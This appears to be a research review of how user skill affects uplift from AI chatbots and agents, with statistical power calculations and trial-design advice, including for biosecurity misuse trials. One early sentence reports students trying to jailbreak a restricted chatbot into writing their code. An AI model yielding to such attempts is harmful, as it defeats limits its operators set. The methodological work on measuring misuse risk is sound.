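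The trial's chatbot was much more limited than an ordinary chat window. It couldn't see the student's code, helped only with syntax, and gave at most five lines of generic code at a time. Five students tried to jailbreak it into writing the program for them. Because of these limits, the trial probably overstates how much more an agent helps people finish a task than ordinary chat does. No trial appears to have randomly assigned people to either an unrestricted chat window or an agent on the same model.

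Students with the agent finished faster and more accurately, using about half as many prompts (an average of 5.8, compared with 11.6). But they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to add features to their page using only the restricted chatbot. The agent users started with better code but understood it less, so they did not do clearly better than the others.

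Before the task, students took a quiz on web programming. Those with higher scores built better pages if they had the chatbot, but not if they had the agent. With the agent, nearly everyone did well. This is direct evidence that an agent can make background skill matter less, but the task may have been too easy to reveal differences in skill. In both groups, students with higher scores understood their code better, so skill still mattered when they had to explain what the agent had written.

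Data from everyday use point in a similar direction. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compared Perplexity's search assistant with its agent, Computer, using sessions in which the same person sent almost the same first request to both. The agent worked on its own for 26 minutes per session and the assistant for 33 seconds. With the agent, a larger share of follow-up requests were for checking or extending the result.

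In a separate account of the study, Yang reports that the agent paused to ask the user for something in 38 percent of sessions, compared with 0.8 percent for the assistant. Most of these pauses were for approval, but in 17 percent of sessions the agent asked an open question to clarify the task. Users stopped the agent about as rarely as they stopped the assistant (3.7 and 3.4 percent of sessions). Yang takes this as a sign that people trust the agent to finish, though it could also mean that they weren't watching.

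The study's main estimate is that the agent cut the time for a task from 269 minutes to 36, assuming, among other things, that a person spends ten minutes overseeing it. The researchers did not measure how long people needed to check the agent's work or how well they checked it. The agent would still be faster if oversight took much longer, but the estimate assumes that its output is usable. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the four researchers work for Perplexity and that the study compares a basic product with a premium one. People also chose when to use each product, and some may have turned to the agent because the assistant had failed.

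### Less skill or different skill

One view is that agents make user skill matter less, because they do most of what users used to need skill for. The opposing view is that skill still matters but is now needed for setting goals and checking work. A simple model shows when each is right. Let g be the chance that a user sets the right goal, a the chance that the agent then does the job correctly, and c the chance that the user spots a wrong result and gets it fixed:

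success = g × [a + (1 − a) × c]

In this invented example, a skilled user has g = 0.9 and c = 0.8. An unskilled user has g = 0.6 and c = 0.2, except in the last row, where the agent asks questions that raise the unskilled user's g to 0.75.

| Agent | Skilled user | Unskilled user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time (a = 0.5) | 81% | 36% | 45 points |
| Right 90 percent of the time (a = 0.9) | 88% | 55% | 33 points |
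| Right 90 percent of the time, and asks good questions | 88% | 69% | 19 points |

A more reliable agent makes checking less valuable because there are fewer errors to catch, but it doesn't help a user who asks for the wrong thing. If the agent never made a mistake, the difference would still be 30 points, all of it from the goals users set. Newer models handle poor prompts better, but they can't infer a goal that only the user knows.

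Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of those about how to do it to Claude. On coding tasks, people in every major occupation succeeded at nearly the same rate as software engineers. Success depended more on knowledge of the problem than on coding skill. People who knew the subject well succeeded more often, recovered more easily from errors, and got more work out of each instruction. The gap between experts and people with intermediate knowledge was modest.

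Anthropic's data are observational, and people choose their own tasks, so an accountant who succeeds with Claude Code may be automating a familiar spreadsheet while an engineer attempts something much harder. Depending on the user, the result is also less reassuring about misuse, or less encouraging about education, than it may look. Uplift trials usually study people who don't know the field. An accountant working on accounts does know the field, so the accountant's success is weak evidence of how much an agent would help a novice in a virology trial.

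*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, 2026) reports a study of 100 students who built programs by describing them to an AI, without editing the code. Both writing skill and computer science achievement predicted how well the students did, and computer science achievement remained a predictor after adjusting for general cognitive skills. The finding on computer science achievement seems to conflict with the results of Balepur and colleagues, perhaps because the tasks were harder or left more for the user to specify. The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether these skills change uplift.

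Checking an agent's work is difficult even for experienced people. In Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025), *Code with Me or for Me?*, developers who regularly used a coding assistant needed less effort with an agent, and it helped with some tasks they might not have finished otherwise, but they still had trouble understanding what it had done. In the trial by Balepur and colleagues, students who reviewed the agent's changes file by file understood their code better than those who let it proceed unchecked (78 percent correct, compared with 62). However, only seven students reviewed the changes this way and six let the agent proceed, and the careful reviewers also had higher quiz scores, so reviewing may not have caused the difference.

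An interface can help people with both jobs. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia*, Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues (2026) asked 14 programmers to add one feature to a website with Claude Code and another with Aporia. Aporia uses the same model but asks the programmer yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether authors should be able to see who reviewed their papers. It keeps a list of the answers and writes tests to check the code against them.

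After each task, the programmers described from memory how their program behaved, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. One programmer wrote that people with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but the program let them open the PDF. With Claude Code, 12.1 percent of the rules that programmers described were wrong, compared with 4.7 percent with Aporia. Those percentages represent roughly 18 and 7 errors from only 14 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Programmers also made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, without reporting significantly more effort, and nine said that it raised points they hadn't considered.

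All 14 participants knew Python and used coding agents several times a week. They could also answer the questions, because anyone who has thought about a review process can say who should see what. A novice planning a laboratory experiment might understand a question about which DNA fragments to use but not know the answer.

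## How to measure the effect of user skill

Nobody has settled how much user skill matters, with chat windows or with agents, partly because most uplift trials are too small to measure it. A trial that can reliably detect an average uplift usually can't tell whether skilled users gained more than unskilled ones. Detecting that difference takes several times as many people, unless it is very large.

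### Why differences between users are hard to detect

Suppose N people take part in a trial, half of them with the model, and their scores have a standard deviation of σ. The estimated uplift is one half's average minus the other's. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now suppose half the people in each arm are skilled. The interaction is the skilled users' uplift minus the unskilled users' uplift, so researchers have to estimate four averages from N/4 people each:

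√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the main effect, which is the average uplift across both groups. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so researchers need four times the sample to detect an interaction as large as the main effect. If the interaction is half as large, they need sixteen times the sample, because they have to halve the standard error again.

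Andrew Gelman gives this derivation in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), and his 2023 explanation adds examples. If the main effect is an average uplift of 20 points and the interaction is 10, one group gains 15 points and the other 25. If the interaction is 20, they gain 10 and 30. If one group gains 40 points and the other nothing, the interaction is twice the main effect, and measuring it takes no more people than measuring the main effect. Gelman considers an interaction half the size of the main effect a reasonable starting point, but this is an assumption. The effect of prompting skill could be larger if unskilled users get almost nothing from a model.

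*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises planning for about four times the sample when testing an interaction. That is enough only if the interaction is at least as large as the main effect.

### A trial of 150 people

If about half of the participants succeed at a task, σ is about 0.5, and the uplift measured in a trial of 150 people has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result when the effect is real. This requires a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, or 23 points here. The table assumes the average uplift is 23 points and half the participants are skilled.

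| Unskilled users' uplift | Skilled users' uplift | Interaction | Chance that 150 people reveal it | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 points | 29 points | 11.5 points | 10% | 2,400 |
| 11.5 points | 34.5 points | 23 points | 29% | 600 |
| 0 points | 46 points | 46 points | 80% | 150 |

A trial of this size, such as Active Site's wet-lab trial, can reliably detect a moderator only if one group gets all the benefit.

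Most uplift trials are small. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. Many effects are smaller than 23 points. Detecting an average uplift of 10 points takes about 780 people, and detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 12,500.

A significant interaction in a small trial is also likely to be exaggerated. With 10 percent power, only unusually large estimates reach significance, and Gelman calculates that these overstate the true interaction more than threefold on average. The research methods blog Data Colada suggests that many published interactions exist because researchers looked for them after the main result disappointed, for example by splitting the sample according to the age of participants' fathers.

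### Assigning training at random

Researchers can avoid some of this cost by following Vaccaro and colleagues' recommendation to deliberately vary the things most likely to increase uplift, including participants' training, the tools built around the model, and the chance to practise.

A study that randomly assigns both the model and a course has four groups, and it estimates the course's effect on uplift as an interaction. If the course helps people only through the model, the study can instead compare trained and untrained users, as described earlier. That comparison has a standard error of 2σ/√N and needs only a quarter as many people for the same precision.

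Few experiments of this kind have been large enough to reliably detect effects of the size researchers should expect. In *The Role of Instructional Guidance in Generative AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), 119 students at Michigan Technological University reviewed lecture material in one of three ways. Forty-five used only the slides, 37 used an AI tool however they liked, and 37 used the same tool while following a five-step method for questioning it. The material, the tool's settings and the review time were the same for both AI groups, so a difference between them would come from the method. But with 37 people per group, an experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 0.65 standard deviations. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for 0.3 to 0.4 when the likely effect is unknown, and an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.35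 requires about 130 people per group.

An experiment like this tests one course, so even if four hours of training make no difference, six months of daily use might. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) followed students for longer, in a compulsory introductory programming class. Students took a pre-test in week 1, received one of four randomly assigned kinds of instruction in week 8, and took a test immediately afterwards and another about six weeks later. The last test was on paper without AI, so it could measure what students remembered but not how well they worked with a model.

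The trained groups can also differ in other ways, such as the time of day of their sessions in the Gap Inc. experiment. Farach and colleagues balanced the groups on how comfortable people were with AI, but that could not remove the difference between a morning and an afternoon session.

### Measuring skill before assignment

Researchers can also measure people's existing skill, then randomly assign access to the model within each skill level. This shows whether skilled users gain more from the model, but not whether their skill is the reason.

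*Principles and Guidelines* calls AI literacy and knowledge of the field the strongest expected moderators, and says researchers should measure both before assignment. After assignment, a few days with a chatbot may change how people rate their own skill. Active Site collected its baseline surveys in the fifth session of the wet-lab trial, when participants already knew which arm they were in. Measurements taken too early can be out of date by the time the study starts. In the programming class, students' habits with chatbots may have changed during the seven weeks between the pre-test and the lesson.

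A poor measure of skill greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. Suppose a questionnaire misclassifies 20 percent of skilled people and 20 percent of unskilled people. The measured interaction is then only 60 percent of the true one, and the trial needs 2.8 times as many people. A trial also needs more people when few participants are skilled. If skilled people are 20 percent of the sample instead of half, it needs 56 percent more people, and if they are 5 percent, it needs more than five times as many.

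A short test would probably measure skill better than a questionnaire. Researchers could give everyone the same model and a task unrelated to the trial, then score how much of the model's ability each person gets out of it. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a practice attempt at the kind of task in the trial, because researchers can adjust the final scores for the practice scores. If the two sets of scores correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed.

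### The same model in two interfaces

Giving people the same model through two interfaces isolates the effect of the interface. For this reason, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) places the Turkish mathematics trial, which compared a plain GPT-4 chat with a guided tutor, among the strongest evidence on the subject. The tutor changed only the instructions and guardrails around the model, so any company that builds on a model could copy its design. But the trial measured only the combined effect of these changes.

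The groups being compared also have to be studied at the same time. *StudentBench* (2026) used AI tutors to prepare people for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, and compared minimal instructions to the tutor with more detailed ones. In an early pilot with 312 people and three models, learners gained more on average when the tutor had minimal instructions. With two later models, learners gained more when the tutor had detailed instructions: 18.8 points against 15.3 for Claude Opus 5, and 19.2 against 14.7 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The later comparison used groups studied at different times, and the researchers say it does not isolate the effect of the instructions. The reversal could come from the models, the people or the instructions.

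*Principles and Guidelines* warns against bundling AI with a better interface. If the treatment group gets a model inside a well-designed tool and the control group gets a blank page, the tool's checklists and layout may account for part of the uplift. The recommended control is the same interface with the AI features switched off. This works for a guided tool, which may still be useful without its model. It makes less sense for an agent or for a chat window, which does nothing without a model. For those, it is more realistic to compare two interfaces that both contain the model and describe the result as the effect of a complete product.

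Testing whether an interface makes skill matter less also means measuring an interaction. If everyone has the model, comparing skilled and unskilled users in two interfaces takes the four groups and larger sample described above. Adding skilled and unskilled control groups for each interface gives eight groups and a standard error of 8σ/√N. Detecting an effect the size of the average uplift would then take sixteen times the sample needed to detect the average uplift itself.

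### Running participants' prompts on other models

Researchers can take the prompts that participants typed in a trial and send them to other models. If a newer model answers them correctly and the trial's model did not, the trial's model was too weak for prompts of that quality. If both models fail on those prompts but correctly answer an expert's prompts about the same task, the participants' prompts were the problem. Researchers can also score the model's replies separately from participants' final answers, as the Oxford medical trial did, to see how often people got a good reply but still gave a wrong answer.

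Researchers can run the queries logged in an earlier trial on newer models without recruiting new participants. Zhang and colleagues, for example, could do this with their biology novices' queries. This helps because trials are hard to repeat, though one of Paskov's interviewees described reviewers asking why a study had not tried another model, as if it were a benchmark that could simply be rerun.

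The method works best on the first message of a conversation. Later messages respond to the original model's replies, and make little sense if a different model has replied differently. A language model could write the user's later messages instead, but simulated users are much more cooperative than real ones. A rerun also doesn't capture how people adapt their prompts to a better model, as they did in the image-copying experiment, so it probably understates what a new model's users will achieve. It also can't show whether they would believe a correct answer.

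### What changes during a trial

Even a well-designed trial can go wrong while it is running. The specialists Paskov and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 had three main worries related to skill.

People keep getting better at using AI. One interviewee said that the same group, studied again six months later, would perform differently because they would be more familiar with language models. Uneven skill between the arms of a study can also distort the estimate of uplift. The interviewees suggested screening people for skill, balancing it between arms, adjusting for it afterwards, or training everyone. Training everyone makes the average easier to interpret but reduces the differences between users, so it is the wrong choice for a study of those differences.

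They also worried about control groups that use AI anyway. One interviewee pointed out that people in a drug trial who aren't given the drug usually can't get it, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot. Despite Active Site's blocks, 4 of the 76 people in the control arm reported using AI occasionally, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The problem could be much larger in a trial that people do at home, and it could hide the effect of skill, because the people who are best with AI are the most tempted to use it. Suppose skilled users gain 20 points from a model and unskilled users gain 10. If 30 percent of the skilled people in the control arm secretly use a model and get the full benefit, and none of the unskilled people do, the skilled group's measured uplift falls to 14 points. The difference between the two groups' uplift then falls from 10 points to 4.

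The interviewees suggested separating the groups physically, restricting devices, and letting people admit to cheating at the end without losing their pay. Bonuses for good performance make the task more realistic but also give the control group a reason to cheat. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends logging what people actually use. The main analysis should compare everyone by assigned group, and a second analysis should estimate the effect on people who followed their assignment.

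Models can also change without notice. One interviewee's team found that a model refused far more requests after an update, and they could no longer get the earlier version. If a change reaches everyone at once, the comparison between arms remains fair, but the result no longer applies to a single version. This happened in the wet-lab trial, where GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. If some participants get the new version before others, differences between versions can look like differences between users. Developers could prevent these problems by guaranteeing researchers a fixed version until the study ends.

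Companies often release new features in stages, and an interviewee suggested that researchers could get larger samples by treating the order of release as a natural experiment. If the order is unrelated to users' ability, researchers could compare early and late groups to estimate uplift among thousands of users, and use their earlier activity to measure skill. This method suits ordinary work much better than misuse, because companies can't ask their customers to attempt misuse.

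### Typical users or skilled ones

Researchers also disagree about whose uplift to measure. For a product that helps people at work, the average effect on typical users is an obvious choice. For misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues focus on determined bad actors because a few people could cause most of the harm.

The average can almost completely hide a small group of users who gain a lot. Suppose 3 percent of users gain 50 points from a model and everyone else gains nothing. The average uplift is then 1.5 points. If about half the participants succeed, a trial would need about 35,000 people to detect that reliably. A trial of 150 would include four or five of the users who stand to gain, divided between the two arms.

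Those who prefer the average also have a good argument. Some people do well in any trial by luck, so labelling the best performers as skilled afterwards exaggerates the effect of skill. Researchers who want to know about skilled users should recruit them in advance for a separate trial. This also avoids the interaction problem, because 150 skilled people are enough to detect a 23-point uplift in that group. The larger sample is needed only to compare their uplift with that of others.

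Researchers still have to decide what "skilled" means. In Amazon's study of weapons planning, Gupta and colleagues defined non-experts by their knowledge of the field. For a chemical scenario, participants needed at least one college course in chemistry or a related subject but could not have finished a degree in one. Nuclear scenarios had no minimum. They excluded people with no skill or with medium or high skill, then compared group averages. This design fits company safety rules that are mostly about non-experts, but it provides little evidence about a biologist with bad intentions or a beginner who is unusually good with chatbots.

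*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that studies should report uplift separately for each relevant group and level of expertise. Lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of practical skill still limits them. Organised groups can turn the same information into action by pooling skills and equipment. State programmes may gain proportionally less because they are already capable, but a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms, so the user with the largest measured uplift may not be the most worrying.

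### Description or statistical tests

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers who ran the ten-person proinsulin pilot doubt that it makes sense to test statistically whether uplift occurred. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that success is too hard to measure. They want researchers to record each mistake and each exchange with the model, and to give observations of behaviour the same weight as the numbers. They add that regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer.

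Watching volunteers in their pilot pointed to a possible safeguard that comparing success rates would not have revealed. The volunteers struggled with invented details about laboratory equipment, which suggested that models could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common biology equipment.

One proposed rule for sample size is to make the treatment group about as large as one divided by the probability that the imagined attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1 percent chance of giving up, the group would have about 100 people, so that researchers can notice uplift that occurs 1 percent of the time. But a group of 100 has only a 63 percent chance of containing even one such case, and a 95 percent chance requires about 300 people. A single success also doesn't show that the model caused it.

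Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they want trials with at least 95 percent power to detect the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also object to treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety. They say researchers who want to claim that a model is safe should run an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any uplift above a limit chosen in advance. *Principles and Guidelines*, by contrast, puts more weight on avoiding false positives and recommends a P value below 0.005 for new claims. At 80 percent power, that requires about 70 percent more people than the usual threshold of 0.05.

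The Los Alamos approach is a good way to find out how people succeed and fail, and probably the best use of a study with ten participants. But it can't measure how much skill changes uplift, and developers have to make a yes-or-no choice about release even if regulators don't.

### What a result for untrained users tells a developer

If untrained users do much better with a model, more experienced users can probably do at least as well, and the developer has good reason to add safeguards before release. If untrained users gain little, they may just have used the model badly, in which case the result is closer to a lower limit than an upper limit on what people will eventually achieve.

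Some companies have relied on very small trials. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 novices that informed the release of Beam, a model whose files anyone can download. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the company concluded that the model gave no material uplift. But if each group had ten people, the trial had 80 percent power only for an effect of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. If the model truly gave no uplift and half the participants succeeded, an equivalence test would need about 860 people to have an 80 percent chance of showing that uplift was within 10 percentage points of zero. It would need fewer if success were rare.

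The decision is harder for a model like Beam because the developer can't take it back. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add safeguards when users become more skilled, but once people have downloaded a model, they can practise with it and build better tools around it for years. Testing a trained group, or a group with an agent built for the task, would roughly show what these more practised users could do. The gap between their results and those of untrained people would suggest how much the risk could grow.

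A finding of little uplift can go out of date within months. Two new models came out during Active Site's trial, which ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared almost six months later. The Los Alamos team notes that even a change to the interface could raise or lower uplift, so a result may be out of date before the next model comes out. A finding of large uplift should last longer, since newer models and more experienced users are unlikely to make it smaller, although better safeguards could.

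Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total change. If four releases in a row each add 5 points, every comparison looks minor, but the total is 20 points. One of Paskov's interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline, such as people working without any AI, avoids this problem but becomes less realistic as AI spreads into ordinary tools.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting uplift between trials with a regression on a model's benchmark scores. A developer would run a new trial only when the forecast crossed a threshold. There isn't enough data to fit this regression yet. Of the nine public evaluations of harmful tasks in their review, four don't state a sample size and only one has public data. A forecast based on past trials would also assume that users stay as skilled as the people who took part in them.
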